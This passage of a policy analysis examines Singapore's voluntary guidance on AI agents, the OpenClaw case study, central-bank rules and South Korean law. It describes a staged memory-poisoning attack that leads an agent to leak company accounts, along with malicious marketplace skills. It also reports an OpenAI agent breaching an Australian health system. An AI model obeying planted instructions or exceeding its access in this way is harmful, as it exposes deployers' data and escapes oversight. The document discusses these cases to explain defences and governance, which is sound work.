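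| Case studies | None |

By this test, the advice on software limits, human approval and change management is substantive for almost any deployer. The material on identity, suppliers and groups of agents is substantive for some deployers, and the rest is mostly explanation.

The structure hardly changed. IMDA kept the four dimensions, the five harmful outcomes, the four levels of human involvement and the four kinds of checkpoint. In January, IMDA asked readers whether the framework needed other dimensions. In May, it repeated the question word for word, without saying what answers it had received.

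The case studies are harder to classify than they appear in the table. IMDA presents them as practical examples of responsible deployment but does not say whether it endorses every detail. A deployer might reasonably copy Dayos's risk tiers as if they were part of the framework, but it might equally copy Tencent's permanent approvals for shell commands, which are more doubtful.

IMDA's summary of what is new also omits the expanded advice on agent identity, including cryptographic verification and central tracking. These are among the most demanding additions, and a security manager who read only the summary would miss them.

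PDPC's summary of the 2020 revision also omitted at least two changes. In 2019 PDPC wrote that its framework "should be used by" organisations that rely on AI predictions for decisions affecting individuals. In 2020 it wrote that they "should consider using" it. PDPC had also given processing a bank loan as an example of a decision with less impact on the individual than medical diagnosis, and it replaced the loan with a product recommendation. This was an improvement, since refusing someone a loan can do serious harm. Both agencies said they were listing only the main changes, but a careful deployer still has to compare the full texts.

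The update of 5 June was much smaller. The file that IMDA published on 20 May had 51 pages and thirteen company and agency case studies. The June file adds a two-page case study from MSD, bringing the totals to 53 pages and fourteen case studies. IMDA kept the version number and added the new date to the cover, so a company that cites "version 1.5" should also give the date. The new case study only illustrates the guidance, so a deployer that had read the May text did not need to change anything.

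### Guidance for a single product

IMDA has also used the framework to advise on one product, OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack. OpenClaw began as a hobby project and spread very quickly after its release in November 2025. IMDA published its *Case Study* (2026) on deploying OpenClaw responsibly on 14 May 2026, six days before version 1.5 of the framework, which includes a one-page summary of the case study.

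By late April, a public database listed over 400 known vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, with more than 100 rated high and more than 10 critical. Users can extend the assistant with "skills", files of instructions that anyone may upload to a public marketplace. Security researchers found 341 malicious skills there on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. Some installed software that steals data from Apple computers.

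OpenClaw's default settings made these problems worse. The agent inherits the permissions of whoever installs it, so it can open any file that person can. If a retailer connected it to a shared Slack channel, it might accept instructions from anyone in the channel. Its long-term memory also allows an attack in stages. An attacker can first tell the agent to gather all financial data in one place when it prepares a report, and later tell it to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each instruction looks harmless, but together they make the agent leak the company's accounts the next time someone asks for a report.

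IMDA's advice follows the four dimensions but is far more concrete than the framework:

- Run the agent on a separate device or cloud machine, and keep the open-source version away from critical systems.
- Put the off switch, the network limits and the logging somewhere the agent cannot change them.
- Give the agent placeholder passwords, and have a separate service insert the real ones when it sends a request.
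- Test the approvals. If someone asks the agent to "clean up the folder", it should show what it would delete and wait.
- After an attack, rebuild the system from a clean copy, because poisoned memory can survive a restart.

IMDA says that many of the underlying principles apply to other agents. But version 1.5 leaves out the advice on placeholder passwords, on protecting the off switch from the agent and on rebuilding after an attack, even in its summary of the case. A retailer with a different agent would have to read a paper about a product it does not use to find it. CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* repeats the advice on rebuilding and refers readers to both of IMDA's texts.

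Six months from a product's release to official guidance is quick for a government agency, though others were quicker. IMDA's references include safety advice that Microsoft published on 19 February and a report of Chinese guidance dated 23 March. Chinese authorities also told government agencies and state-owned enterprises in March to avoid installing OpenClaw on office equipment, according to People Matters (2026). IMDA's paper appeared three months after the worst early rush of malicious skills.

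A separate paper is still a sensible format for this kind of advice. OpenClaw's developers had released over 100 updates by 27 April, and a framework that tried to follow them all would need constant revision. IMDA can let a product paper go out of date without revising the framework. But some readers may give such a paper more weight than its voluntary status suggests. MLex's *Singapore uses OpenClaw case study to signal AI governance risks* (2026) described the OpenClaw paper as a signal of "emerging regulatory expectations".

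### Who helps to write the guidance

IMDA says version 1.5 incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. The acknowledgements list 62 organisations under "industry", including technology suppliers such as Amazon Web Services, Google and Salesforce, banks such as DBS and OCBC, and consultancies such as Ernst & Young and PwC. A few, such as the Singapore Computer Society and Interpol Singapore, are not companies. IMDA also thanks eight government bodies, including the financial, cybersecurity and competition authorities and the Ministry of Education.

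Eight organisations appear in the acknowledgements of the 2019, 2020 and 2026 frameworks: DBS, Grab, IBM, Mastercard, Microsoft, MSD, OCBC and Salesforce. This gives IMDA advisers who have seen several generations of the technology. In the 2020 framework, MSD described Jennie, a chatbot for IT questions that passed an employee to a person after three failed answers. In the 2026 framework, MSD described how it governs agents across the company. However, 52 of the 62 names in the 2026 acknowledgements were not on the 2020 list.

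The 2026 acknowledgements list no trade union, consumer association or university. They also omit the Ministry of Manpower, although IMDA discusses the loss of entry-level work. In 2020, PDPC's advisory council included consumer advocates, but the 2026 acknowledgements don't show anyone representing customers. The agentic framework is weakest on what customers would care about most, such as the reasons for a refusal and a way to get it reversed. The choice of contributors may partly explain that weakness, but so may IMDA's decision to write for deployers.

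The list is not a complete record of who took part. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* says that the head of the law firm's technology practice contributed some of the additions, but the list does not name the firm. He may have contributed through one of the bodies it does name. A consumer group could also have commented without being listed, although IMDA promised to acknowledge contributors.

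### The case for and against drafting with companies

The best argument for relying on companies is that they know things IMDA cannot learn without deploying agents itself. Cyber Sierra discovered that its agent was relying on expired documents only after building it. GovTech, itself a government agency, had to roll out coding assistants before it found out which safeguards its developers struggled with. Companies with such experience can also describe it quickly, while IMDA could hardly have run fourteen deployments of its own in 118 days.

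But IMDA's requests for examples favour successes. In version 1.0, IMDA sought case studies that "demonstrate good practices", and in version 1.5 it seeks examples of responsible deployment. A retailer whose agent had paid a fraudster would have little reason to reply. Several published cases describe problems found during development or testing, but none describes an agent that its owner withdrew or a mistake that harmed a customer. Readers therefore learn which safeguards companies like but get much less evidence about which ones fail.

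Some contributors also sell the kind of testing the framework recommends. Of the five firms accredited in October 2026 to test AI systems, four (AIDX Tech, Knovel, PwC and Resaro) are named in the acknowledgements. MDDI's launch statement had quoted Resaro's co-chief executive praising the framework for laying foundations for "AI agent assurance", which Resaro sells. This overlap is not evidence of anything improper. Singapore is small, and the people who know how to test agents are likely both to advise the government and to seek accreditation. Testing is also good advice regardless of who gives it, but these firms gain if IMDA recommends more of it.

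The reading list shows a similar shift. In version 1.0, the further reading on technical controls listed two items, both from Singapore government agencies. Version 1.5 adds six more, all written by Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies' engineers understand agents very well, but their guides may well steer readers towards controls that their own products offer.

IMDA's framework does not include the submissions or explain why some suggestions were accepted and others rejected, which makes these interests harder to judge. In its invitation to comment, IMDA promises contributors an acknowledgement but not a reply. Readers can see, for example, that version 1.5 removed the word "when" from the definition of autonomy, but they cannot tell whether a company asked for the change, whether anyone objected, or whether it was only a copyedit.

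Publishing every submission might discourage companies from admitting problems, which would make the examples even more positive. IMDA could instead publish a short table of the main suggestions and its reasons for adopting or rejecting each, without naming the companies. It could also invite anonymous accounts of failures. Neither step would need to delay the next version by much.

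## Voluntary guidance and its limits

Each company decides whether and how to use the versions IMDA publishes. A retailer with a refund agent, for example, may follow version 1.5 closely, adopt parts of it, or ignore it.

### What "voluntary" means

No law requires an organisation to adopt any of the three frameworks, to register that it has, or to explain why it hasn't. The 2020 framework also says that adopters may find some elements irrelevant, so a company can claim to follow it without meeting any minimum standard.

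Existing law applies whether or not an organisation adopts the guidance. PDPC wrote in 2020 that adopting its framework "will not absolve organisations from compliance with current laws and regulations". It did offer adopters one legal advantage, which was help in demonstrating that they had accountable practices for managing and protecting data. If the refund agent leaks customers' addresses, the retailer can show the regulator who approved the agent and what limits they set. Those records may help its case, but it still has the same duty to protect the addresses. PDPC also warned that following the framework does not amount to complying with sector-specific rules, such as those for finance, healthcare and law.

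Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act applies whether or not a company has adopted an AI governance framework. AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026) reports that an employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, used an AI-generated script to send emails and exposed more than 95,000 customers' addresses. The Act covers such a leak whether a person or an AI model wrote the script, and it requires organisations to notify the regulator of any breach that affects 500 people or more.

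Companies also have to be truthful about what they have adopted. A retailer that advertised compliance with the agentic framework while ignoring it could face a claim for misleading consumers.

### How guidance gains force

Guidance can bind a company in practice without any new law. *AI Regulation In Singapore And Hong Kong* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes both places as building "concrete expectations" about risk management and human accountability while relying on existing laws and voluntary frameworks. Such expectations can become obligations in at least four ways.

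The simplest way to make the framework binding is a contract. An insurer, an online marketplace or a corporate customer could require the retailer to follow it, and the retailer would then be in breach of contract if it didn't. Minister Josephine Teo also expects buyers to care about safety, and argued in *Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* that a company able to give high assurance on safety will stand out from its competitors and probably attract more interest. That is plausible for a bank choosing a software supplier, but less so for someone buying a kettle, who has no way to compare the safeguards on two shops' refund agents and little reason to try.

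The government has similar power as a buyer. GovTech plans to extend its coding assistants to vendors and contractors, who would presumably have to accept the safeguards that come with them. Teo (2025), in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at HLP (AI)*, described GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which maps the risks of an agent's components and capabilities and prescribes safeguards. The government is already revising its cybersecurity requirements for suppliers, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore to update cybersecurity standards and vendor obligations amid AI-enabled threats*. It could put agent safeguards into tenders in the same way, drawing on GovTech's framework.

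Sector regulators can go further because they supervise companies continuously. The clearest example is finance, where the central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published principles for the use of AI in November 2018. Almost eight years later, it issued detailed guidelines on AI risk that set out what its supervisors expect.

Courts may use guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care. In August 2026 Cai Yinzhou, a member of parliament, asked what standard of care applies to deployers whose agents act without human review of individual decisions. MDDI set no standard in its reply but pointed to the agentic framework. The ministry can't decide what a court will find reasonable, but a lawyer suing the retailer would cite the exchange.

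The lawyer might also quote the ministry's summaries, which are sometimes stricter than the framework. In a reply of 6 May, MDDI (2026) said organisations should not allow "high stakes or irreversible actions" without human review. Under that wording, an employee would have to approve even a S$20 refund, though the framework lets an agent make small payments unsupervised. The ministry probably didn't intend to tighten the advice, and a court would presumably prefer the full text. Still, the retailer has to plan without knowing which wording someone will hold it to.

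### Where Singapore has legislated

Singapore has no general AI statute, but Parliament has passed several laws that cover particular uses of AI. The law firm HSF Kramer's statement that Singapore has no AI-specific legislation is therefore true only of general statutes.

The first was a 2024 amendment to election law. During an election period, it bans digitally made or altered online content that realistically depicts a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do. The ban covers fakes made with ordinary editing software as well as those made with AI, which may be why lawyers don't count it as an AI law. The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act followed in 2025. According to Conventus Law, it provides for an Online Safety Commission, planned for June 2026, to deal with harms that include AI-enabled harassment and doxxing (publishing someone's private details).

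Older and more general laws cover other harms. In a reply of 7 July, MDDI (2026) cited the Online Criminal Harms Act, which the police can use to disrupt AI-enabled scams, and the Workplace Fairness Act, which was not yet in force. Under the Workplace Fairness Act, an employer would be responsible for discrimination by an AI recruitment agent just as it would for discrimination by a manager.

| Area | Main instrument | Force |
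|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes | 2024 amendment to election law | Binding |
| AI-enabled scams | Online Criminal Harms Act | Binding |
| Online harassment | Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act | Binding once in force |
| Unfair hiring | Workplace Fairness Act | Binding once in force |
| Personal data | Personal Data Protection Act | Binding |
| AI in banks and insurers | MAS guidelines | No penalty for a breach, but supervisors take it into account |
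| AI in healthcare | Ministry of Health guidelines | Guidance |
| What chatbots disclose | IMDA transparency guidelines | Voluntary |
| AI agents in general | Agentic framework | Voluntary |

Singapore chooses between law and guidance one area at a time. MDDI gave its criteria in the July reply: how people deploy the technology, what kind of harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively. MDDI repeated the same criteria when a member asked about compulsory disclosures for AI in healthcare and other sensitive uses.

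The areas with binding law also involve people who mean to do harm, such as scammers and makers of election deepfakes, though the ministry did not mention this. Such people would ignore voluntary advice. A retailer usually wants its refund agent to work, so advice has some chance of changing what the retailer does.

The July reply also set two conditions for new rules: existing measures must be inadequate, and the government must be able to design "a suitable response". Election deepfakes met both, since the harm was specific and a ban was easy to write. For agents, the second condition is harder to meet than the first. Sylvia Lim, an opposition member, had asked in May what would trigger a move from the voluntary framework to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI named no trigger and replied that the uses of agents and the appropriate safeguards were "still evolving". That is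 a fair description, but it will probably still be true in 2028, so waiting for safeguards to settle could delay enforceable standards for a very long time.

### What the central bank asks of banks

The MAS guidelines of 7 October 2026 fall somewhere between the agentic framework and a statute. They apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* notes that this includes AI agents. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations:

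- oversight of AI risks with clear accountability;
- identifying, assessing and managing risks throughout an AI system's life;
- managing the risks of AI that comes from third parties;
- applying the guidelines in proportion to the risk.

The first expectation is firmer than its counterpart in the agentic framework, which does not recommend that deployers name an owner for each agent. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS expects the board and senior management to oversee AI risk and set the institution's risk appetite and policies. At Bank of Singapore, where agents help to draft memos on clients' wealth, directors would therefore have to know how much error the bank will accept in those memos and who is accountable for it.

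The third expectation also affects companies that MAS does not supervise. A bank that has to manage the risks of a supplier's agent will use its contracts to require logs, test results and notice of changes. A small software company that sells to one bank may then find it easier to offer the same terms to all its customers.

Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* explains that breaking MAS guidelines is not a criminal offence and carries no civil penalty, but how well an institution observes them can affect MAS's overall assessment of its risk. A bank depends on MAS's good opinion in a way that a retailer does not depend on IMDA's, so in practice a bank would be unwise to treat the guidelines as optional. When MAS consulted on the draft, Conventus Law judged it less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act but still likely to require major compliance work.

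Banks should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on staff capability and controls throughout an AI system's life by 7 October 2028. A consortium of 24 organisations, including banks and insurers, had already helped write a practical handbook, which MAS published in March 2026.

MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs on agents. It has also worked with financial institutions and technology firms on Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, the checking system that came up in Parliament in November. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that the system also checks each action against preset risk limits before it goes ahead, and that participants have tried it in payments, wealth management and compliance reviews. Like a refund cap in payment software,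 the system doesn't rely on a person reacting as fast as the agent.

### The case for guidance

Speed is the easiest advantage to measure. IMDA took 118 days to get from version 1.0 of the agentic framework to version 1.5. MAS opened its consultation on 13 November 2025 and issued its guidelines 328 days later, and the last of them take effect two years after that. The guidelines are not a statute, but they still take 1,059 days to go from first draft to full effect. If IMDA kept revising its framework every 118 days, it could publish about nine revisions in that time.

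The second argument for voluntary guidance is uncertainty. In February 2026 Cai asked whether IMDA would require content filters and watermarks for high-risk AI tools, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing and that it would update its policies as they matured. Premature rules can be harmful. If Singapore had made version 1.0 compulsory in January, companies would have had to set up human approvals without the later advice to check whether the approvers were paying attention. They might have spent money on approval screens and had less left for hard limits, which are probably more effective.

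MDDI also sees guidance as a way to learn before legislating. It said in July that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for later policy. Finance partly supports this view, since banks had years of experience with the 2018 principles before MAS wrote its guidelines. The argument is weaker for ordinary retailers because IMDA mostly hears from companies that volunteer, while MAS can ask a bank what went wrong.

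Singapore's small size is also an argument against binding rules. Many of the models and platforms its companies use come from abroad, and a foreign supplier may not redesign a product for one small market. It might withhold the product instead, leaving local companies with a worse choice of agents. Singapore has more influence if it helps write standards that larger markets also adopt. The government is pursuing this through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which Singapore will chair in 2027. AsiaOne reports that the government plans to promote international standards and common testing tools for agents in the region. But the argument about size applies mainly to rules on how products are built. Requiring shops to tell customers when they are dealing with an agent, or to report serious incidents, would not force foreign suppliers to redesign anything.

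### Who follows advice, and who pays when they don't

Careless companies can ignore voluntary guidance, which is its obvious weakness. Suppose 1,000 retailers use AI agents to issue refunds, and a cap in the payment software reduces a retailer's chance of a serious loss from 10% a year to 1%. Two hundred cautious retailers would have set a cap without any advice.

| What happens | Retailers with a cap | Expected serious losses a year |
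|---|---|---|
| No framework | 200 | 82 |
| Only the cautious 200 adopt the framework | 200 | 82 |
| The framework persuades another 300 | 500 | 55 |
| Every retailer sets a cap | 1,000 | 10 |

In the second case, the government could truthfully announce that a fifth of retailers had adopted its framework, even though the framework had prevented nothing. Its effect depends entirely on the retailers that change their behaviour. A law would come closer to the last case if it required the right thing and somebody enforced it.

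How many retailers change their behaviour probably depends on who bears the loss. A false refund of S$900 costs the retailer money, so it welcomes advice on preventing one. Wrongly refusing a S$60 refund costs the customer that amount and saves it for the retailer. The retailer still has some reason to prevent this, since angry customers leave bad reviews, but much less. Guidance therefore works best where the deployer pays for its own mistakes and worst where customers or strangers pay, and the agentic framework already covers those harms in less detail.

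People who suffer such harms have to rely on the courts, though hardly anyone would sue over a S$60 kettle. On 7 May, Cai asked whether the ministry was considering strict liability for harm that occurs despite reasonable precautions. MDDI (2026) replied that courts can apply existing principles of tort and contract, and that it would keep studying whether there were gaps in accountability.

The voluntary framework also produces little information about failures, because it has no provision for reporting incidents outside the company. The data protection law would require a retailer to report a large leak of personal data, but not the loss of S$20,000 to a fraudster. Without reports, IMDA cannot tell whether serious failures are rare or just unreported, which undermines the argument for learning before legislating. Officials can learn a lot from companies' successes, but they also need to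 know about failures to apply the ministry's own test of whether existing measures are adequate.

### How many companies have adopted it

There is little official evidence of adoption. In the foreword to the 2020 framework, the minister S Iswaran wrote that he and his colleagues were "heartened by the diversity of organisations" that had adopted its practices, but he gave no number. The agencies' published figures mostly count participants, such as companies that gave feedback, supplied a case study or tested an application in the AI assurance sandbox. These figures show that large and technically able organisations take the programme seriously, but they give little indication of whether small businesses, such as a shop with ten employees, do too.

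The government has also not described how it would check compliance. In February, Cai also asked how the ministry intended to audit AI models for compliance with the Model AI Governance Framework. MDDI mentioned its guidelines and the AI Verify toolkit in its reply, but no audit. This follows from the framework being voluntary, since it makes little sense to audit people for compliance with guidance they never agreed to follow.

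A survey would be more informative if it asked companies about particular measures, such as whether their payment software enforces a refund limit. Asking only whether they had adopted the framework would not establish much, because a company can adopt as little of it as it likes. IMDA could check some measures without companies' cooperation. For example, it could send test customers to 300 randomly chosen shops with AI agents and estimate, to within about six percentage points, the share that tell customers they are dealing with an agent. Repeating the test a year later would show whether practice was improving, though influences other than the framework might explain part of any change. IMDA would need companies to open their records to check caps, logs and override rates, which are not visible from outside.

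### The same agent under South Korean law

South Korea chose a statute, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, the day Singapore launched the agentic framework. The Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-impact" AI, which covers listed areas such as healthcare, hiring and loan screening, and lighter duties on generative AI. The government said at the outset that it would not impose fines for at least the first year, which runs until 22 January 2027.

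If the retailer opened a Korean branch with the same refund agent and the credit-scoring model it uses for instalment plans, it would probably count as a business that provides AI services. The boundary between providing AI and merely using it is somewhat open to interpretation, however.

| Question | Singapore | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Tell customers that they are dealing with AI? | Recommended | Compulsory |
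| Enforce a refund cap in software? | Recommended | No specific duty |
| Have a person approve large refunds? | Recommended | No specific duty, since refunds are not on the high-impact list |
| Explain and supervise credit decisions? | Recommended in 2020 | Compulsory if the model counts as loan screening |
| Maximum fine under the AI rules | None | 30 million won, about US$20,000 |

For the refund agent, the Korean Act adds one binding duty, to inform customers, but it doesn't cover the payment tool, which is the dangerous part. Singapore's guidance covers far more of what could go wrong, but the retailer is free to ignore all of it. The Act makes a bigger difference to the credit model, because rejected applicants in Korea can rely on it when they ask for the main reasons. In Singapore, they can rely only on a recommendation from 2020.

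A list of high-risk areas works reasonably well for systems that make decisions, because legislators can name the decisions that matter. It works less well for agents, because the same software becomes dangerous when someone connects it to a payment system, and legislators might not think to list a shop's refund desk. Copying the Korean Act would therefore leave out much of what the agentic framework covers. Even after the grace period ends, a fine of US$20,000 would hardly deter a large retailer.

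### The statements of October 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government health system. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities some weeks later. At least three members of Singapore's parliament then asked how their own government was managing such risks.

In a written answer on 6 October, Teo said that no Singapore agency had received a report of a cyberattack on its systems by an unsupervised AI agent, and that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) led with the safeguards. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI took about two months to notice what its own agent had done.

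The next day MDDI's Tan Kiat How told Parliament that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them. He also urged companies to "take appropriate care and responsibility" when they deploy agents (*Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks*, Tan, 2026). He said sector regulators already work with critical infrastructure operators on safeguards, "whether voluntary or not".

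MDDI (2025) had said most of this a year earlier, in a reply of 14 October 2025. It called many of the risks "extensions of existing challenges", said that existing rules applied, and announced that it was "reviewing how to adapt and strengthen" them. Tan used nearly the same sentences. In between, IMDA had published both versions of the agentic framework. But the earlier review had led to more guidance, with no new duties for deployers in general, and nothing in the repeated wording suggests that the next one must end differently.

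The October statements do go further on two points. Teo referred to stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, though she did not promise that they would be compulsory. On incident reporting, Alex Yam, a member of parliament, asked whether AI developers have to notify the authorities promptly when something goes wrong. Tan replied that Singapore "certainly welcomes" leading AI companies taking responsibility, but could not just wait for others to report that they were hacking it. He added that the government would keep reviewing its incident reporting rules for possible updates.

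The statements look like the next step in the existing approach. They fit the July criteria, under which the government legislates when existing measures fail and it can design a remedy. They also fit the government's cautious reply in November on a national registry for agents. A general duty on private companies that deploy agents, whatever their sector, would depart from this approach.

If Singapore does impose a binding duty, it will most likely be to report incidents. Singapore already has reporting rules that it could extend, and the AI Verify Foundation outlined a broader scheme in 2024. Officials could also require reports before agreeing on which safeguards work, so they would not need to wait for the technology to stop changing. A retailer whose agent paid S$20,000 to a fraudster, for example, would have to report it, which might warn other retailers before they lost money in the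 same way.
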